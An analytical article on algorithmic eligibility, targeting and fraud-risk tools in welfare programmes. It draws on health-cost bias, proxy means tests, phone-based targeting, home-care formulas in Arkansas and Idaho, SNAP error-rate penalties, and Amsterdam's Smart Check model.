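Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. The program referred a larger group of patients to their own doctors, who could consider them for extra care. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2% if the patients with the most active chronic conditions had been chosen. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch a classifier's mistakes should expect them to correct similarly little if they mostly see the cases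 the classifier has picked out.

The study covered patients with commercial insurance or Medicare and a program for allocating extra care, so its numbers don't apply to Medicaid eligibility. The mechanism is still relevant, because both spending and enrolment depend partly on how easily people can get what they need. A model trained on either also learns the effects of obstacles to access.

Using fewer features helped here as well. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 available features, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 on current health. The smaller model found more of the high-need patients, however many places the programme had, and selected more Black patients.

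A better label is the more direct remedy. Where collecting the true outcome for everyone costs too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group. For Medicaid, trained caseworkers could fully determine the eligibility of a random sample of residents, including people who never applied. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool for comparing labels, which its developers tested on the health-cost case with a sample of 1,024 patients. Such a tool can help choose between existing labels, but it can't supply one that nobody has recorded.

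Medicaid eligibility, unlike health, mostly has an exact definition, so an agency has an option that the hospital lacked. Once it knows someone's income, household, age and immigration status, it can apply the law directly with a coded rule, which needs no training data or labels. A classifier is useful only where a fact is missing or a rule calls for judgement, as with the medical frailty exemption from the new work rules. If a state trained a model on its past exemptions to find frail people, the model would learn which sick people had managed to get a doctor to confirm their illness.

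### Models for outreach

The gap between eligibility and enrolment makes past enrolment a flawed label for deciding cases, but an agency can use the same gap to find people who are missing out on benefits. In *Closing the SNAP Gap*, Ray (2025) uses the gap as the label for a model that predicts which ZIP codes are among the poorest 30% by family poverty and also among the 10% with the lowest SNAP enrolment.

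Ray first tried to combine several measures of hardship into one index, but poverty alone predicted SNAP enrolment better. She then labelled the places where poverty was high and enrolment unexpectedly low, and left poverty and enrolment out of the features because they define the label. Her best model uses only access to a vehicle and the share of adults whose education ended with high school. It did better than more complex models based on decision trees. Lack of transport was the most stable barrier from 2014 to 2023.

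The same fact can have opposite effects in a screening model and an outreach model. If people without cars enrol less often, a classifier trained on who received benefits would lower their scores and push them towards refusal. An outreach model would put their neighbourhood near the top of the list for a visit. Mistakes also do less harm in outreach. Sending a mobile office to the wrong ZIP code wastes some money, but nobody there loses a benefit.

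Ray's label also has weaknesses. People in a poor area aren't necessarily eligible for benefits. College towns, for example, can look under-enrolled because students have low incomes but face special SNAP rules. An agency could also list the ZIP codes where enrolment is low relative to poverty without a model, since it can look up both figures. The model is more useful as a source of clues about why people in those places don't enrol.

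*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes a model that researchers worked on with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to estimate which tenants are at risk of becoming homeless. Its label is whether people later used homelessness services, so it misses those who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers looked at 12 months for each person to include the winter, when more homeless people in the county go to shelters. They deliberately ignored the eligibility rules for rental assistance because the rules changed often and were poorly documented, and because the researchers wanted the county to know about the people in greatest need even if those people didn't qualify.

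South Korea runs outreach of this kind nationally. Its welfare "blind spot" system combines data from many sources to find people in crisis who may be missing out on help. The government started it in late 2015, after a mother and her two daughters died in Seoul in 2014. According to SBS Star's *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold*, the system identified 110,000 people in 2015 and 1.37 million in the latest year counted. The share who received support rose from 16.0% to 63.9%.

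Most of that support came from private organisations, which helped 579,000 people. About 298,000, or 22% of those identified, received public services such as the basic livelihood benefit. The figures don't show how many of the rest were ineligible for public benefits and how many were eligible but didn't receive them.

Finding someone in the data also does not ensure that they get help. Asia Business Daily's *Jeon Nam-do Councilor Choi Seon-guk Points Out 'Inadequate Management'* reports on a similar tragedy in Suwon, where another mother and her two daughters died. Choi, a provincial councillor, said the system had classified them as "non-targets". In Choi's own province, officials put 2,681 cases in that category in 2018 and 11,514 in 2021, typically because the home was empty, the person had moved or nobody could reach them.

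## Scores that estimate poverty or care needs

A program can check a household's income against a limit only if the agency knows that income. In many low- and middle-income countries it doesn't, because most people farm or work informally and leave no tax or payroll records. Governments there often use a proxy means test, which scores each household on its visible traits. American states have a similar problem with home care for disabled people, since no database records how much help someone needs to get dressed. They give each applicant a long questionnaire and use a formula to turn the answers into a decision.

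### How a proxy means test works

The designers start with a survey of a few thousand households. Interviewers record in detail what each household eats and buys, because consumption is usually easier to measure than irregular earnings. They also note traits that are easy to check, such as the number of children, the material of the roof and whether the family owns a phone. The designers then use a regression to find the weights that best predict consumption per person from these traits.

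For everyone else the agency collects only the traits, often in a visit of about 15 minutes, and applies the weights. The usual formula predicts the logarithm of consumption:

log(*predicted consumption*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ,

where each *x* is a trait and each *w* its weight. Because of the logarithm, each trait multiplies the estimate instead of adding to it. An invented test might start from $3.00 a day per person, multiply by 1.2 for a cement roof and by 1.3 for a fridge, and multiply by 0.9 for each child. A family with a cement roof, three children and no fridge then scores 3.00 × 1.2 × 0.9³ = $2.62. If the cut-off is $2.00, the agency refuses the family.

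Suppose the father broke his leg last month and the family now lives on $1.50 a day per person. The score stays at $2.62 because the roof is still cement.

### Why the poorest score too high

A regression estimates each household's consumption as roughly the average for households with the same traits. It therefore overestimates the consumption of families who are worse off than their traits suggest and underestimates it for those who are better off. Overestimates are far more common among the poorest households, because bad luck that the traits don't show is part of what made them so poor.

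The size of the error depends on how much of the variation in consumption the traits explain, a share called *R*². Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, put it at between 40% and 60% for most proxy means tests. Let *y* be a household's true position, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean of log consumption. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

average predicted position = *R*² × *y*.

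With an *R*² of 0.5, the model places a household one standard deviation below the mean only half a deviation below it, on average.

Suppose the poverty line is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, which makes one household in five poor. The predictions for households at −1 spread around −0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Only households with a prediction below −0.84 qualify, so the test misses about three in four of the households at −1. The agency can compensate by raising the cut-off to about −0.6, so that one fifth of all households qualify, but the test still misses just over 57% of those at −1.

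The same model misses about 60% of the poorest fifth with the original cut-off and about 43% with the adjusted one. It misses a smaller share of households far below the line, but even at two standard deviations below the mean, the adjusted test misses about one in five. These errors occur even when the data are perfect and the software has no faults. An agency can reach more of the poor by raising the cut-off further, but it then has to pay more households above the line or pay everyone less.

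### How many poor households the tests miss

The error is at least as large in real data. In *Reaching Poor People*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) applied standard tests to survey data from several African countries. For the poorest fifth of households, predicted consumption was 50% to 100% higher than actual consumption. On average, the tests classed 80% of poor households as not poor. The figure was 55% in Nigeria and 95% in Ethiopia.

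*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018), which covers nine African countries, found that the tests were better at keeping out people who weren't poor. In most of the countries, they could at least halve the number of such households in a programme. Methods designed with the poor in mind generally did better than the standard regression. One of these, quantile regression, can aim at a low point in the range of consumption among similar households instead of at the average.

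Kidd and Athias used national household surveys to check 42 schemes that were already running in 25 countries. For most schemes, they defined the intended recipients as the poorest households, up to the share the scheme covered, so a scheme covering 7% of households should reach the poorest 7%. The last column below adds how many intended recipients a lottery with the same number of places would miss.

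| Programme | How it selects people | Share covered | Intended recipients missed | Missed by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | Proxy means test | 45% | 29% | 55% |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | Simple means test | 14% | 44% | 86% |
| Peru, Juntos | Proxy means test | 16% | 46% | 84% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net | Proxy means test and community selection | 20% | 69% | 80% |
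| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | Proxy means test | 7% | 82% | 93% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | Proxy means test | 7% | 96% | 93% |

The proxy means tests missed 60% of their intended recipients on average. The highest error, 97%, was in a public works scheme in Rwanda that let communities choose the participants. Brazil's scheme had the lowest error among those for the poorest quarter or less, and it used income rather than proxies. Kidd and Athias mostly credit Brazil's quotas, which gave more places to municipalities with more poor households.

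Exclusion errors are hard to interpret without knowing how many households a programme can cover. Indonesia's error was 82% and Uruguay's was 29%, but Indonesia's programme had room for only 7% of households, which makes it hard to pick the right ones. Peru's test did far better than chance, while Guatemala's did slightly worse than chance.

These figures reflect problems in practice as well as the formula's own error. Interviewers fail to find some families, and a family's circumstances may change in the years between surveys. In India, corruption probably accounts for part of the poor result. Many tests also take a household's region into account. This improves the average prediction, but a destitute family in a prosperous district is less likely to qualify than an otherwise identical family in a poor one.

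Kidd and Athias favour universal benefits, and their figures support the claim that such benefits reach nearly everyone. Mongolia's payment for all children missed 2% of them. But Mongolia was paying for far more children than a poverty programme would, so comparing the two is little help in judging which approach does more good with a given sum.

Even a perfect household score would leave out many people in need, because families don't share everything equally and poor sanitation or disease can affect a whole district. Brown and colleagues compared household wealth with nutrition in 30 African countries and found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households.

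### Errors in the survey behind the score

The calculations so far assume that the survey measured consumption correctly. If it didn't, the test is trained on faulty labels, as a classifier trained on past enrolment is. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, measured the harm these errors cause, using data from Tanzania and Malawi.

The Tanzanian data came from about 4,000 households that researchers had randomly assigned to eight ways of reporting consumption. Some households kept diaries, while in others a member tried to recall what everyone had consumed. In a large family, one person rarely knows what all the others ate and bought, so recall makes large families look poorer than they are.

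Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on the recall data and another on the diaries, then applied both to the same households. The recall model classed 53% as poor and the diary model 39%. The recall model missed fewer poor households but admitted many more that weren't poor, so each family got less from a fixed budget. It also gave too much weight to large family size as a sign of poverty, so a widow living with one daughter was less likely to qualify than a family of eight with the same consumption per person.

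To add up the harm, they counted a dollar as worth more the poorer the person who receives it. They compared a household's consumption *c* with the poverty line *z* and gave each dollar the weight

(*z* / *c*)^ρ,

where ρ is how much a society dislikes inequality. If ρ is 1, a dollar for a household at half the poverty line counts twice as much as a dollar for a household at the line. By this measure the recall data accounted for nearly 30% of the loss from targeting errors. The share was almost half when only closely supervised diaries served as the standard, but that estimate rests on just 105 households.

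In Malawi, poverty was 61% in the harvest season and 69% in the lean months before it, so a model trained on lean-season data classed too many households as poor when applied to the harvest season. Switching the training data from one season to the other changed the result for 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones. A more flexible machine-learning model predicted consumption better than a simple regression did, but it caused a larger welfare loss, mainly because it classed more households as poor, which reduced the payments.

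How much misreported consumption matters depends on how a programme uses the score. *A very poor means test?* finds that misreporting raises targeting errors by 10% to 34% when a programme uses a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day. The effect is small when the programme takes a fixed share of households, such as the lowest-scoring 30%, because misreporting hardly changes how households rank. Dietrich and colleagues' main results use a fixed line, so the two findings are compatible.

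Outsiders can rarely check these scores. Dietrich and colleagues looked at ten public cash programmes in East Africa that use proxy means tests and found that most had not published their scoring weights.

### Phone records in Bangladesh and Togo

Visiting every household is slow and expensive. Phone companies already hold records of who calls whom, how long they talk and when they buy credit, and these patterns differ somewhat between richer and poorer people. A model can learn the differences from a few thousand surveyed households and then score every subscriber without further visits.

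Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared estimating poverty from phone records with older methods in southern Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households. They surveyed 5,006 households about their consumption and asked for permission to use their phone records. Their phone model used 1,578 statistics for each subscriber, including how often people added credit and how many different numbers they called. Their proxy means test used 45 household traits. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, where 12 to 25 residents ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest.

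They ran a similar comparison, without the meetings, on data from a programme in Togo that GiveDirectly and the government had run in 2021.

| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households to select | 21% | 29% |
| Poorest households found by proxy means test | 52% | 63% |
| Found by phone records | 32% | 50% |
| Found by community meetings | 26% | – |
| Found by lottery | 21% | 29% |

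Bangladesh's proxy means test missed 48% of the households it was meant to identify, close to the 43% in the idealised calculation above. The phone model missed 68%. Phone records did better in Togo partly because the sample covered the whole country, where wealth varies more than within one district. The Togolese sample also left out everyone whose phone number the researchers couldn't match, and a phone-based programme would certainly miss those people.

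The phone method avoids the cost of household visits, which leaves more money for recipients, but in Bangladesh a visit cost only about $1.25. With a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, the proxy means test would have left $229 for each recipient and the phone method $236. The extra $7 does little to make up for finding 20 percentage points fewer of the poorest. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the proxy means test would have achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect, cost-free selection, compared with 45.1% for phone records and 38.8% for community meetings.

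In Togo the order was reversed, with 68.1% for phone records and 65.7% for the proxy means test. The budget was about the same, but the programme had to screen twice as many households, and visits cost about $4 each. After paying for the visits, it had $78 left for each recipient, compared with $82 under the phone method.

Whether phone records or a proxy means test works better depends on the budget per household screened. If visits cost $4, phone records do better below about $15 per household using the accuracy figures from Bangladesh, and below about $51 using those from Togo. Of 95 countries with data, 66 spend more than $51 and would do better with a proxy means test. Ten spend less than $15 and would do better with phone records. For the other 19, the better method depends on how well phone records work there.

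These estimates are for a single payment soon after the survey. Using the same survey for several years spreads its cost, which favours the proxy means test, but the test loses about nine percentage points of accuracy for each year the data age. Phone models also go out of date as people change how they use their phones.

Each method picks different people. Community meetings chose more widows and widowers than the other methods, perhaps because neighbours knew of hardships that the data missed or because they cared about more than consumption. The phone model gave priority to subscribers who made few calls and ranked households without a phone last. In Bangladesh only 4% of households had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the rest, but that may not hold elsewhere.

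When the researchers later asked 1,100 households about the programmes, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone process. The gap may not reflect the methods alone, because the two programmes paid very different sums at different times and the researchers had explained almost nothing about the phone method. Still, a family that loses out can argue with its neighbours at a meeting far more easily than it can dispute 1,578 statistics about its phone.

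### Would paying everyone be better?

Defenders of targeting can reasonably argue that, even with these error rates, it can give the poor more money than equal payments to everyone would. Suppose a government has $1,000 for 100 households, 20 of them poor. If it pays everyone equally, each household gets $10 and the poor receive $200 in total. If it instead uses the idealised test to select 20 households and pays each $50, about 11 of the recipients are poor, and they receive about $550 in total. That is almost three times as much for the poor as a group, although about nine poor households get nothing.

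Screening costs narrow the gap. At $1.25 per household the poor still receive about $480, but at $4 they receive only $330.

Using African data, Brown and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, a common form of the proxy means test reduced poverty only slightly more, on average, than equal payments to everyone. Flat payments to simple categories, such as households with young children, did about as well. When the researchers allowed for delays in running the tests and for changes in families' circumstances, the simpler methods did better on average.

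Aiken and colleagues' results look more favourable to targeting, because a lottery achieved only about a third of the benefit of perfect selection in both countries. But under their welfare measure, equal payments would do at least as well as a lottery, since extra money helps a family less the more it already has. For example, giving $10 to each of five families does more good than giving $50 to one of them at random. Targeting's advantage over universal payments must therefore be smaller than its advantage over a lottery, but they don't report how much smaller.

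The budget may not stay fixed either, because voters can turn against a programme if they don't understand who gets it. Dietrich and colleagues mention a Ugandan grant for vulnerable families that ended in 2015 because communities didn't accept how recipients were chosen.

A proxy means test is easiest to justify where money is short, poor households are a small minority and visits cost little, but those conditions don't help the nine families who qualified and received nothing.

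### Scoring the need for home care

Medicaid pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. More than five million Americans rely on this help, according to *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025). Applicants must meet Medicaid's financial rules, and for most home-care programmes they must also need an "institutional level of care", the care a nursing home or similar institution would provide. Federal rules require a standardised, face-to-face assessment of that need but let each state decide what qualifies.

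An assessor asks how much help the person needs with everyday tasks, and may also ask about memory, behaviour and medical treatment. A formula written by the state, usually with a contractor, then scores some of the answers. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, explains that every state uses some automated tool for this, and each one works differently. Suppose one state requires an applicant to need hands-on help with three daily tasks, while another also counts the need for supervision. A man with dementia who can wash and dress himself but wanders off when left alone would qualify only in the second.

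A proxy means test estimates something that a careful survey can measure. Home-care formulas cannot be checked against such a measurement, because people disagree about how much help somebody needs and how much of it the public should pay for. Osman and colleagues obtained minutes of meetings in which Nebraska's consultants offered to adjust the state's formula so that fewer current recipients would qualify. One consultant called clear-cut eligibility a myth. A state can therefore tighten eligibility by changing a few numbers in the formula, without a public debate about the written rules.

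The formulas are also hard to obtain. Osman and colleagues requested records from all 50 states but gained access to the formulas in only five jurisdictions. Four states refused outright because they wanted to protect their contractors' commercial interests. The researchers conclude that no formula of this kind can be good and that everyone who needs home care should get it. That would settle who is eligible, but a universal programme would still need a way to decide how many hours each person gets.

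### Arkansas's formula for care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care each person received. Since 2013, nurses had visited applicants with a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, called ArPath, and then used their own judgement to set the hours. The state took that decision away from them when it merged two home-care programmes into one, ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions, but a computer program now sorted each person into one of 23 "resource utilization groups" based on their answers and medical diagnoses, and each group came with a fixed number of hours.

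*ARChoices*, a guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers fought the change, lists the old weekly limits as 48 hours in practice for one programme and 56 for the other. Under the new system, most people could get fewer than 40 hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The ARChoices programme served about 8,800 people, and Osman and colleagues report that the formula cut hours for nearly half of them.

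Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, were among those who lost approved care, according to an order by the federal judge D.P. Marshall. Both remained in the programme, so their losses would not have appeared in enrolment figures.

Giving everyone in a group the same hours causes errors even if every answer is right. If people in one group need between 20 and 45 hours and the formula gives them all 30, those with the greatest needs lose the most. Previously, a nurse could allow for a patient who takes an hour to eat. It is also unclear where the hours came from. Legal Aid says the state's Department of Human Services admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

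The lawsuit also revealed faults in the software. The Verge, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that the contractor had installed a version of the formula that didn't properly account for diabetes. A separate coding error affecting people with cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Recipients whose hours fell could not see that a programming mistake was the reason.

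The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours. When Legal Aid proposed going back to nurses' judgement, a federal Medicaid official wrote that the agency would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. With nurses deciding, two people with the same needs might get different hours because different nurses visited them. A formula would give them the same hours, but those could still be too few. A state could limit both problems by letting nurses depart from the formula but requiring them to write down why.

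Seven recipients sued in January 2017, saying the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In that decision, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 a county judge barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule for it. The reason was that the state had not given adequate notice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). The ruling therefore concerned how the state had introduced the formula and did not decide whether 30 hours or 45 was right for anyone.

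The state then adopted a new rule, and the judge lifted the ban after finding that the state had followed the correct procedure this time. By April 2019 nothing was left to decide, so the Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set a yearly care budget, in dollars rather than hours, for each adult with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a spreadsheet known as the budget tool converted some of the answers into dollars, using weights based on past spending.

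Many budgets fell in 2011, and people who asked why got no useful answer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case, K.W. v. Armstrong, came to cover about 4,000 people. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret, but the court ordered the state to disclose it.

Experts could then examine how the state had built the tool. The developers had discarded about two-thirds of the past records because the data were incomplete or made no sense, and had set the formula's weights using the remaining third. If people with complicated needs were more likely to have messy records, the formula was based mostly on simpler cases. The state's own early tests had also produced unexplained differences between regions.

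Better records would not have fixed the whole problem. Proxy means tests and formulas fitted to past care spending both pull estimates towards the average. The tests therefore make very poor families look richer than they are, while the formulas make people with very high care needs look cheaper to support. If two men give the same answers but one needs $30,000 of care a year and the other $70,000, the formula assigns both about $50,000, and the second man's money runs out in September.

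In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's use of the tool violated due process, and the state later agreed in a settlement to replace it.

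## Risk scores for payment errors and fraud

The formulas in Arkansas and Idaho set people's hours or budgets directly. Agencies also use risk scores to choose which cases staff check, but staff still make the benefit decision. Some scores estimate the chance that the agency is paying the wrong amount, and others the chance that a claimant is committing fraud. The check that follows a high score can delay or end the benefits of someone who has done nothing wrong.

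### How a check can cost someone a benefit

The developer trains these models on cases that staff have already checked. The agency ranks new cases by their estimated probability of containing an error, and staff work down the list until they run out of time.

Suppose 100 of an agency's 1,000 cases contain errors and staff can check 200. If they choose at random, they find about 20 errors. If they check the 200 cases with the highest risk scores and find 50 errors, they find two and a half times as many, but they still check 150 households whose benefits were correct. If half of those households get a letter asking for documents, and a tenth of those who get the letter don't answer in time, seven or eight households lose benefits they were eligible for.

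The trouble a check causes depends on what staff do. Comparing a payslip already on file with the figure a caseworker typed takes a few minutes, and the family never hears about it. A fraud investigator in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments.

### SNAP's payment error rate and the new penalties

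American states have a new reason to look for errors in SNAP. The programme's payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits issued, so $100 too much for one family and $100 too little for another count as $200 of error. The rate includes caseworkers' typing mistakes as well as income that a household concealed, so it is not a fraud rate. USDA put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025.

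The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under the 2025 reconciliation law, states with error rates of 6% or more must pay part of that cost from October 2027. The first two columns below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026), and the third applies them to an invented state.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Yearly cost if the state issues $2 billion in benefits |
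|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the payment error rate can cost this state $100 million. Nebraska's rate was that close to the 6% threshold in fiscal year 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026). Because the rate is estimated from a sample of households, a state could be put on the wrong side of a nearby threshold by chance.

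In the first year, each state may use the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, the share depends on the error rate from three years earlier, so mistakes that caseworkers make now will affect what their state pays in fiscal year 2030. Washington, D.C., and six states don't have to start paying until October 2028 at the earliest because their 2025 rates were the highest, at 13.33% or more.

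Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill on December 6, 2026, that would postpone cost sharing until fiscal year 2030. Congress has not yet passed the bill. The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay, as does Turman (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*. They object that federal taxpayers would keep paying for the mistakes of careless states. This is a reasonable complaint about the old arrangement, in which states decided who got benefits but paid for none of them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, quoted in the Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026), expects that without a delay states will take SNAP away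 from more eligible families, and that some states may leave the programme.

States could lower their payment error rates by taking benefits from eligible families, because the rate counts only households that receive benefits. Suppose 1,000 eligible households get $300 a month each in food benefits. The 900 with steady incomes have errors totalling $9,000 a month, and the 100 with irregular earnings have errors totalling $15,000. The error rate is $24,000 / $300,000, or 8%. The state then demands extra documents from everyone with irregular earnings, and 50 of those households give up and lose their benefits. Errors fall to $16,500 and benefits to $285,000, so the rate falls to 5.8% and the state avoids the penalty without correcting any errors.

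SNAP enrolment has fallen much further than the Congressional Budget Office predicted. In *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the drop must include many people, such as children and older people, whose eligibility the 2025 law did not restrict. That is consistent with states becoming more cautious, but it doesn't show how much of the drop the penalties caused.

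### A simulation of risk scores and AI flags

A less harmful way to lower the rate is to correct mistakes before the state issues benefits. In a preauthorization review, an experienced worker rechecks a case after the caseworker has decided it. No state has the staff to recheck every case, and many already use predictive models to choose which ones to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated what might happen if states added a language model that read the case file and pointed out possible mistakes.

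The data come from SNAP's quality control system. Each month, states draw a random sample of households on SNAP. Auditors interview them again and work out what they should have received. A difference from what they did receive counts as an error only if it is above a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. The auditors also record which part of the case was wrong and why.

The risk model uses household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the benefit as a share of the maximum, and the time since the agency last approved the household. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees built in sequence, each correcting some of the mistakes of the trees before it. Chohlas-Wood trained separate models for households of one, of two or three, and of four or more on data from 2022 and 2023, and then ranked the 2024 cases. In the median state above the 6% line, the model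 would rank a case with an error above a case without one about 77% of the time.

A risk score doesn't show where in a case the error is, so simulated reviewers working from a score check whole parts of the case, such as all earned income. An AI flag instead points them to one suspected mistake. Chohlas-Wood assumed the following figures.

| | Checking part of a high-risk case | Checking an AI flag |
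|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that the AI flags a detectable error | – | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | – | 80% |

The study simulated the AI's flags without having a language model read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded, randomly marked 80% of the detectable ones as flagged, and added enough false flags that one in five flags was wrong. The study also assumed which errors were detectable, counting mistakes that should be visible in the file, such as a mistyped wage or a misapplied rule, but not income from a job that the household never mentioned.

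In the combined approach, reviewers check all the AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. This brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, the median cost of risk scores alone was about seven times that of the combination. Flags alone were enough in California but not in Massachusetts, where too many errors leave no trace in the file.

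Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the figures in the table. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, about 9.6 of them real, and correct about 7.7 errors. In the same time, the reviewer can check six parts of high-risk cases and, if one in five contains an error, correct errors in only 0.6 parts.

Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions and found that the combination still cost less in most places.

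| Change to the assumptions | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the combination |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| Checking part of a case takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| Risk scores reveal exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 |
| Checking part of a case corrects 90% of errors | 2.5 |

The share of false flags stayed at one in five throughout, although that share matters a great deal to families who might have to answer questions about them. The costs also exclude building the AI tool and connecting it to state systems. The study makes a good case for testing such a tool on real files, but it can't show that one would work.

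It also can't show what would happen to people whom a state wrongly refuses, because the data, like the payment error rate, cover only households that received benefits. The public version of the data also leaves out households that auditors found ineligible. Chohlas-Wood recommends that real trials measure delays, document requests and access to the correct benefit as well as errors.

### Why some households get more checks

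The more facts a household's benefit depends on, the more likely its file is to contain an error. If each fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a pensioner whose benefit depends on three facts has a 6% chance of an error (1 − 0.98³). A couple with several jobs, child care costs and four children might have 15 facts, which gives them a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

Irregular pay also makes errors more likely. SNAP benefits fall by 30 cents for each extra dollar of net income, so a mistake of $187 in monthly net income produces a benefit error above the $56 tolerance. A waiter's income can easily change by that much between the interview and the first payment, while a pension hardly changes. A model trained on these errors will tend to flag large families and people with irregular earnings for review, even though the agency itself makes many of the errors.

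Checking these households more often is defensible if the checks correct real errors. The number of errors found isn't enough to show this, because staff find more errors in the households they check more often. The agency also needs to check a random sample of low-scoring cases, which SNAP's quality control already supplies. The agency can then compare how often checks find an error in each type of household. If 30% of checks on single people find an error but only 10% of checks on large families do, the agency is probably checking too many large families.

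The agency should also record whether each error was an overpayment or an underpayment, because a check that uncovers an underpayment leaves the family better off. For households whose benefits were correct, it should record how long they waited and whether they lost the benefit over a missing document. A check that drives many eligible families away may not be justified, even if the risk ranking is accurate.

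### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Agencies seldom have data as good as SNAP's random sample for training fraud models. They usually train the models on past investigations, which cover only people staff already suspected. Amsterdam's welfare department knew about this problem when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, and tried harder than most agencies to address it.

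A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's screening so that investigators could examine fewer people and find more errors among them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

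The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. They chose a model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features. An advisory council that included benefit recipients still wanted the city to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

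The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares several measures of fairness for the first version of the model. The city gave the newsroom its code and test results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
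| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. As with the two counties in the earlier example, the measures conflict because the groups differed in how often an application warranted investigation. The figures imply that city staff judged investigation to be warranted for about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others.

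Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Under the first model, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. The city's caseworkers had a different bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from Westerners. They did the opposite for applications that hadn't warranted investigation. In the next test, wrongful flags were about equally common in both groups. But the groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse than before.

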